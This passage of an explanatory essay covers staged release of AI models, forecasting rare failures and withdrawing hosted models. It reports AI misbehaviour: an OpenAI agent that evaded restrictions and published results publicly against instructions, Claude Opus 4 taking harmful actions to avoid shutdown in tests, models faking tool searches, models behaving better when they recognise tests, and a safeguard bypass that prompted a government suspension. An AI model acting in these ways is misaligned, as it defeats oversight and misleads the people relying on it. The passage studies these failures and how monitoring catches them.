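A bound of 15 per million is low enough for a fault as minor as misspelling a name, but too high for one that could cause a fatal overdose.

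### Why real trials find less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that the trial's conversations are a random sample of those that follow, but early users usually differ from later ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one in 100 conversations with people on kidney dialysis, who account for one in 10,000 of the public's conversations. The overall rate is again one in a million. But if the first users are 300 software engineers who never ask about dialysis, the trial will not reveal the fault however long it runs.

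A company can gain a lot by choosing its testers well. With the same numbers, about 300 conversations with dialysis patients would have a 95% chance of revealing the fault, while a random sample of the public would need three million. But the company has to suspect a problem with dialysis before it thinks of recruiting the patients, and trials are most valuable for finding problems that nobody suspected.

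Hostile users may also behave differently during a trial. Someone who discovers a way around the model's refusals has a reason to wait until general release to use it, when the company has many more accounts to watch. Vetting makes the trial safer by keeping such people out, but the company then learns less about what they would try.

Other harms take time to appear. A man who talks to a chatbot every night may drift away from his friends over six months. A four-week trial can't show this even with ten million participants, and a longer trial would delay the release.

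Some harms appear only at scale, when many people are using a model or many AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) are running at once. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and each passenger's agent checks for a new seat every second until it finds one. The airline's website can handle 50 of these agents during a limited release. If 50,000 do the same after a wider release, the website crashes and nobody can rebook, even though each agent is behaving exactly as it did before.

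Finally, a fault may occur without anyone recognising it. If staff recognise a fault only one time in ten, they are as likely to find it as a fault ten times rarer that they always recognise. A trial of 200,000 conversations then has an 18% chance of revealing a one-in-100,000 fault, instead of 86%, even though the fault will occur twice on average.

### Bing Chat's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company prepared. From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI tried to provoke harmful answers from a version of GPT-4 with no added safeguards, and experts later did the same with Bing's chatbot. Microsoft also simulated conversations on a large scale. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.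 Microsoft then admitted people from a waiting list to learn how they used and misused the chatbot before a wider release.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the Bing chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft hadn't fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment as well as for searching. Users gave 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, so the problem was hard to see in the ratings.

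Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had one of the two-hour conversations and described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns a session and 50 a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Users complained anyway, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 8 March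 it raised them again, to 10 and 120, according to Digital Trends.

Microsoft's limit on session length was a quick and easy remedy, and raising it in steps was a sensible way to continue the trial. While the limit was five turns, users were safe from the strange behaviour of long sessions, but Microsoft couldn't learn from their chats whether its repairs worked in such sessions.

Scott's claim is harder to accept. If 1% of chats are very long, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Not every long chat went wrong, but an employee could have talked to the chatbot for two hours on several afternoons before launch. Microsoft's testers probably had little reason to do so because they expected people to use the search engine for searching. The limited release mainly taught Microsoft how people would use the product, and once it knew that, it could have studied the fault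 internally.

Microsoft also had an earlier chance to learn, because it had been testing a chatbot called Sydney, based on earlier models, in India since late 2020. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, describes a complaint that a user posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. When the user threatened to report the chatbot's rudeness, it replied that nobody would listen. Mollman couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled the ones that became famous three months later.

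The complaint had no effect. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user asked Microsoft to fix or remove the chatbot, and that a customer service representative didn't understand what the posts were about. After the 2023 launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

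People in the smaller trial in India had found the fault and reported it in writing, but the complaint didn't reach anyone who understood it. This weakens the case for learning from the public launch. The newer model might still have surprised Microsoft, since the trial used earlier ones. But if a company adds users without improving how it reads their complaints, it may only collect more complaints that nobody understands.

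### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A company can learn more from a small trial if it measures how close the model came to failing. If a tester makes a dangerous request once and the model refuses, the model might refuse that request every time, or it might comply one time in 100. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes these cases by estimating each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the request will produce the bad behaviour. Testers can estimate it by making the same request many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful answer.

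Different requests have different probabilities, so the chance that at least one of n requests succeeds becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first request, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Much of the total risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. A small sample probably won't include the worst requests the public will make, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad those will be.

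They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier requests. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the riskiest requests, they expect the logarithm of this share to follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extend the line to much larger numbers of requests.

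Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests would succeed one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 would succeed one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the tenfold increase in requests has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, every further tenfold increase will reduce it by a third of what remains.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance that the riskiest request succeeds |
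|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who made each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see only refusals. The company could still learn from the forecast that 100,000 requests will probably include one that works for anyone willing to repeat it about 60 times.

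Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these predictions, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

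They also gave a model thousands of different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability that any prompt would lead to the bad choice, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, a model may choose differently in such a quiz than in real work.

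These are good results for such a difficult problem, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If a company expects 1,200 cases a week, an error of that size means the true number could be anywhere from 120 to 12,000. Most of the misuse tests also measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words.

The more serious limitation is that the small and large samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change or when attackers adjust their requests to the model's answers. Their method therefore helps a company whose trial is too small, but doesn't correct for unrepresentative users. They suggest that a company could update its forecast while people use the model and estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk, which would suit staged release.

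### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, its method for testing a model on realistic conversations before anyone uses it. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last answer, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count how often each kind of bad behaviour occurs in the new answers, and OpenAI uses these counts to forecast how the model will behave after release. If OpenAI releases the model, it can check the forecast by repeating the count on real conversations with the new model.

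In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, after automatically removing identifying information. They left out business customers, the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content that OpenAI forbids, invented facts and lies about using tools.

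They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

| What they compared | Deployment Simulation | Simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether forbidden content would rise or fall, where its rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 correct | 7 of 13 correct (difficult prompts) |
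| The same for all changes, large or small | 20 of 27 correct | 16 of 27 correct (difficult prompts) |
| Estimating the rate of forbidden content for GPT-5.4 | Better in 6 of 9 categories | Better in 3 of 9 (difficult prompts) |
| Estimating the rate of all misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 | Better in 11 of 20 categories | Better in 9 of 20 (assuming no change) |

The simulation's typical error was a factor of 1.5, which is good for behaviour that may occur only a few times in 100,000 answers. But on average it was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. It beat that assumption more often where rates had changed a lot, in 8 of 11 categories. Those are the categories a company most needs to know about, but it can't identify them until after the release.

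Williams and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before looking at the results, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. The first set did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin.

Williams and colleagues' least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The model before GPT-5.4 did this 11 times per 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times, but the true figure was 35.2. A company relying on the forecast would have expected a large improvement, when the fault actually became three times as common. The error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI thinks it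 can reduce. The method did better on GPT-5.1, the earlier model in which calculator hacking first appeared. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation would have revealed the problem before release, although they checked this afterwards.

Realistic conversations are also harder for models to identify as tests. This matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 99% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

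Agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and change things as they work. OpenAI can't safely test an unreleased model this way on live systems, so it had a second model imitate the tools' responses. In a test on its employees' coding work, a judge saw one real and one simulated run and tried to pick the real one. The judge initially mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original run, the matching code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

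Rare faults remain a problem even with so many conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also acknowledges that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. Finding a new kind of fault takes even more evidence. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4 for new misbehaviour, the rule of three would have given a detection limit of about one in 230,000. They set theirs at about one in 35,000 because they wanted to be confident of at least ten examples of any new fault. They also had to assume that their search would recognise a fault that appeared ten times.

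Old conversations also contain few of the requests people will make when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Old search queries, for example, would have included no two-hour conversations with Bing's chatbot about its feelings. But Microsoft could have replayed the chatbot's conversations from India, and a grader looking for hostility might have caught what the support staff missed.

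Outside researchers usually can't use the method in its best form because, as OpenAI points out, companies can seldom share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to share. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. An outsider could use estimates this accurate to question a company's claim that a fault is extremely rare, but not to settle whether it has become 50% more common.

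### OpenAI's paused long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI paused a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI explained that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only inside the company. In another, it took a series of steps that looked acceptable individually but not as a whole.

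Tests on short tasks can miss faults that appear in longer ones, partly because a longer task gives a rare fault more chances to occur. If each action has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, a task of ten actions has a 0.1% chance of including a serious error, but a task of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. The risk from a real model may be higher, because the actions of a model that keeps trying after a refusal aren't independent. Bing's chatbot had a similar problem with long conversations. A company could have run many short tests and still known little about how either system would behave over a long task or conversation.

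Besides writing new tests, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor for whole runs that can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

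That was reasonable evidence for restoring limited access, which is all OpenAI did. It would be weak evidence for a wide release because OpenAI designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, and the model might fail in a different way next time. The model also didn't necessarily attempt the same bad action when OpenAI replayed a situation, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

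The episode is still a better example of learning from limited use than Bing's preview. OpenAI monitored a restricted group of its own staff, recognised the failures and stopped to deal with them. Ordinary Bing users in India had to explain a fault on a support forum, and Microsoft then released the product much more widely without understanding what they had found.

But restricting access to the model did not keep its effects inside OpenAI. The model published its results as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own. This did little harm because the method was useful, but it shows that a trial of an agent can affect people who never had access to the agent.

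OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It didn't publish the number of runs, so outsiders can't judge how reassuring that is. If there had been 3,000 runs, all comparable to later ones, and OpenAI had recognised every serious evasion, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 1,000 runs. That rate might be acceptable for a small group whose work OpenAI watches closely, but if customers started a million runs a week, it would allow up to 1,000 serious evasions in that time.

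## How a hosted model is suspended, rolled back or retired

OpenAI could pause its long-running model easily because only a limited group of its own staff used it. A provider can also withdraw a model that millions use, but doing so interrupts their work and may draw strong objections. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and brought it back within days because users protested. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off its newest models worldwide to comply with a US government order, and customers waited 19 days to get Claude Fable 5 back.

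### How a provider redirects or blocks requests

A provider sends each request for a hosted model to machines running a particular version of it. Developers who use an API write the version's name into their software. The name for Fable 5.2 is "claude-fable-5-2", according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In a chat app, users pick a model from a menu or accept the default.

Because the provider controls how requests to a hosted model are handled, it can withdraw the model without changing users' software. It can send the requests to a different model or answer them with an error message. It can also keep the model running but restrict who uses it, how much or for what.

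Some model names always refer to the same version, while others refer to whichever version is newest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives an example of each from OpenAI's API: "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to a fixed version from November 2024, while "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave developers the version that ChatGPT was then using. If OpenAI rolls back a faulty update, developers using the second kind of name get the repair automatically. Those using a fixed name never receive the faulty update, but they also miss improvements. When OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, it had published no fixed copy of GPT-4o's later versions, so developers who wanted to keep using GPT-4o had to go back to the November 2024 version.

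A provider can also redirect single messages to a different model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Redirecting messages lets a provider withdraw a model from its riskiest uses and keep it available for everything else, but users who select a model can't be sure it will write every answer.

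### Why withdrawing a model is costly

Cutting off a model is technically simple, but replacing it in a customer's software can take a long time. Suppose an insurance company uses a hosted model to sort claims. Its staff have spent two months adjusting the model's instructions, and the model now sorts 98% of a test set of old claims correctly. With the same instructions, a newer model sorts only 94% correctly, even though it is better at most other tasks. If the company has three months' notice, it can rewrite the instructions while the old model keeps working. Without notice, it has to accept more errors or sort the claims by hand, and its contracts may promise customers a decision within two days.

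The provider also loses income. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that Fable 5.2 writes. A customer whose software generates a billion tokens a day pays $40,000 a day for them, or $760,000 over 19 days. The provider keeps part of this if the customer moves to one of its cheaper models, but none if the customer moves to a competitor.

A rollback is least disruptive when the earlier version does nearly the same job. In April 2025 OpenAI could replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update with a version people had been using a few days before. But a company that withdraws its most capable model has only weaker ones to offer, and some customers will have bought the withdrawn model for tasks the weaker ones can't do.

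### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The department used its export-control powers, which it more often uses to restrict sales of sensitive technology to other countries. It acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

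CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking other countries' internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago with an American address, bank card and employer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

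When Fable 5 was suspended, new conversations opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, existing Fable 5 conversations ended in an error, and developers' requests to it failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. Anthropic's other models kept working. Subscribers were to have Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, so they lost most of that period. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the suspension had affected British customers too, and asked how far the country should depend on foreign technology.

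The disruption could have been much worse. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses had time to build anything important on it, and those that did could probably go back to the model they had used the week before.

Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | – |
| 12 June | The government issues its order and Anthropic suspends both models | 0 |
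| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | 19 |

The government lifted the order 18 days after the suspension and 21 days after the launch. Some accounts are less exact, such as *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), which rounds the period down.

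Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. About 100 organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained access to it on 26 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This order makes sense if the main worry is misuse. The government could decide whether it trusted 100 known organisations, but anyone might use Fable 5, so Fable 5's return depended on better safeguards.

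Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the model was slightly less useful when customers regained access. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and would soon have to pay extra for it. After complaints, Anthropic extended full access for paying subscribers until 12 July, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

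### Was the suspension justified?

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and officials at first described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic argued that one narrow bypass did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It later tested several less capable models, some from other companies, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

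Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can check part of its claim. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the bypass probably didn't justify cutting off every user.

However, officials had to decide before anyone had done these tests. If they wait for complete evidence about a dangerous model, attackers may use it in the meantime, whereas a provider can undo a mistaken suspension of a hosted model in a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for letting a government act quickly, but it doesn't explain why the government withheld its reasons from the company that had to fix the problem, or why its order applied only to foreigners. American criminals could have used the same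 bypass, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users.

Lifting the order didn't restore the earlier relationship between Anthropic and the government, and Bove called the result a "fragile truce". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* says the company also agreed to report malicious use and to work with officials on security for future models, and that the Commerce Department kept the right to restore the restrictions. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

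Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose to judge how much a bypass adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale could help distinguish bypasses that call for a suspension from those a company can repair while people keep using the model. But the companies drafting it would lose money from a suspension, so they have a reason to set a high threshold for one.

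Anthropic went public in November, although DW had described the suspension, when it began, as a potentially major setback for the company's plan to sell shares. A short suspension doesn't have to do lasting damage to a company, but Anthropic could blame this one on the government. Investors and customers might be less forgiving of a company that had released a model with a serious fault.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

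GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. OpenAI doesn't seem to have expected much resistance. Wu recalls that during the GPT-5 launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Thousands of people protested GPT-4o's removal within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying subscribers. In its later retirement notice, OpenAI said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style (OpenAI, 2026).

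OpenAI published that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now adjust ChatGPT's settings to make it friendlier or more enthusiastic.

If 100 million people use ChatGPT on a given day, the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o would be 100,000 people. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only subscribers could choose their model. If 5% of daily users were subscribers and OpenAI's figure counted all users, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. That small share supports OpenAI's claim that most people had moved on, but it doesn't show how much the model mattered to the people who stayed.

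Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. As the retirement date approached, some users started building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What the #Keep4o protesters wanted

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025, around the time GPT-4o was first removed. Two researchers read every post. They found signs of emotional attachment, such as grief for a lost friend, in about 27% of the posts, and dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks in about 13%. Some posts expressed both. One person who ran a creative business described GPT-4o as a partner and its sudden loss as a huge blow.

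Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people protest in terms of their rights. About 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%, but there were only 31 of them. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice showed no clear difference in how often they mentioned grief or friendship. Lai concluded that the way a company makes a change can matter as much as the new model itself. That is plausible, but people who write that a company has forced something on them are likely to mention their rights anyway, so we can't tell from the posts whether a gentler transition would have prevented the protest.

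Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them, and could assign up to two reasons to each:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
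| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support with tasks and a shared history of work | 11% |

Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding a replacement. Many protesters didn't accept that a replacement was possible, which may explain the low share. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement in February 2026, so six months of extra access had not satisfied the most committed users.

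Neither study can show what most ChatGPT users thought. Both collected posts with a protest hashtag, which people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use. The accounts in Wu's sample posted about ten times each on average, so very active protesters probably influenced the percentages more than people who complained once. The studies are much better evidence of why the protesters cared than of how many people agreed with them.

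### The arguments for keeping and removing GPT-4o

The protesters' practical argument is easy to defend. People had paid for a service, learned how to use it well and then lost it with no chance to prepare. A Reddit user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), who had relied on GPT-4o to criticise fiction, complained that GPT-5 invented things twice in one session and pretended to have read a story when it hadn't. A newer model can be better for most people but worse for a particular person's work. OpenAI accepted this when it gave subscribers more time.

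The emotional argument for keeping GPT-4o is harder to assess. Some people wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression, and suddenly removing it could hurt someone who relied on it every day. But its warmth was also part of what made it risky, as its sycophantic update had suggested. According to Wu, OpenAI listed reduced "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model".

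*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes the complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. It suggests treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new models were worse. That describes some of the protesters, but not those who had lost a work tool. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that a model built to respond warmly to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the people most harmed by a model may be the hardest to withdraw it from.

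OpenAI did not use this argument in its retirement notice. It cited low usage, improvements in newer models, and its wish to concentrate on the models most people used. It also left GPT-4o in the API, which would be odd if it had considered the model too dangerous for anyone to use. OpenAI may have thought, without saying so, that developers would handle the model more carefully than lonely people in a chat app.

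OpenAI had good reasons to retire GPT-4o eventually, but its reason for removing it overnight in August 2025 was poor. There was no emergency, since the model had been public for more than a year and OpenAI was willing to restore it within days. A few months' notice would have let people finish projects and save conversations. It might also have helped those who were attached to the model, although any extension gives a harmful attachment more time to grow. OpenAI could have given vulnerable users a definite end date and help finding other support.

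### Ordinary retirement schedules

Software companies usually deprecate a product before they remove it, announcing that it will end and advising customers to move. Wu cites earlier research on APIs that recommends this sequence, with timely warnings and information about alternatives. OpenAI gave about three months' notice of GPT-5's retirement from ChatGPT, but only 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final retirement.

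Businesses tend to get more time than individuals. ChatGPT Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 until 19 February 2026, six days after its general retirement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations can also switch on older models for a limited transition period, as OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains. In the API, models often remain available after they are removed from ChatGPT. The extra time is sensible for software, which may stop working when a version disappears, while someone in a chat app gets an answer from another model. But individuals, who made up much of the #Keep4o protest, get the least time.

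Companies retire old models mainly because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* states that the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. To answer quickly, a provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive processors. If a model needs eight processors and receives ten requests a day, they may sit idle for most of the day. With 20 such models, the provider would tie up 160 processors for 200 daily requests.

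A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted this argument because OpenAI seemed to keep about 100 models available in its API. Both could be right, since OpenAI may be willing to pay more and some of its models are small. The commenter also thought that starting an old model once a month would cost very little, though this would do little for a business that needed the model every day.

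### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, and keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring back a retired model if it later finds a good reason to. Customers can't demand that it do so, because Anthropic promised only to store the weights.

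Anthropic gave several reasons for not deleting retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Another reason was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when the testers left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to behave this way if retirement doesn't mean deletion. Its most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. It now interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, but it hasn't promised to act on them.

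Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use it and developers can request access, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and made no similar promise for other models. OpenAI could have satisfied many protesters by doing the same with GPT-4o, but that would also have kept the model available to people it might harm.

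### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

The US government used export controls to act against Fable 5 because it had no law designed for withdrawing an AI model. The European Union has such a law in Article 93 of its AI Act, which allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission can also request that a provider comply with its legal duties, or that it take measures to reduce a risk across the EU if an official evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about that risk.

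The Commission can fine a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may begin a structured dialogue with the provider. If, during these talks, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter.

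Withdrawing a hosted model and recalling it differ little in practice, since the provider can stop offering the model and disable it for existing customers at the same time. The provider would also face a problem similar to Anthropic's in June, because it would have to stop serving people in the EU. This is easier than checking people's nationality, but some of them could use software to hide their location.

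The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

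On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the incidents as the first test of the new powers. But by early December there was no public report that the Commission had used Article 93 against any model.

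The European procedure is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June, because a provider could normally see the concern and respond before losing its customers. It is also likely to be slower. The US government stopped public access to Fable 5 on the day it sent its letter, while the Commission was still reviewing companies' answers in October, more than a month after its first requests.

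## What cannot be recalled after release

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission could make a provider withdraw a model, but the provider can withdraw only what it still controls. By then, other people may have copied the model's weights, trained their own models on its answers, or shared pictures they made with it, and competitors may have changed their plans because of it. These effects can all outlast the withdrawal by months or, in some cases, decades.

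### Leaked and deleted weights

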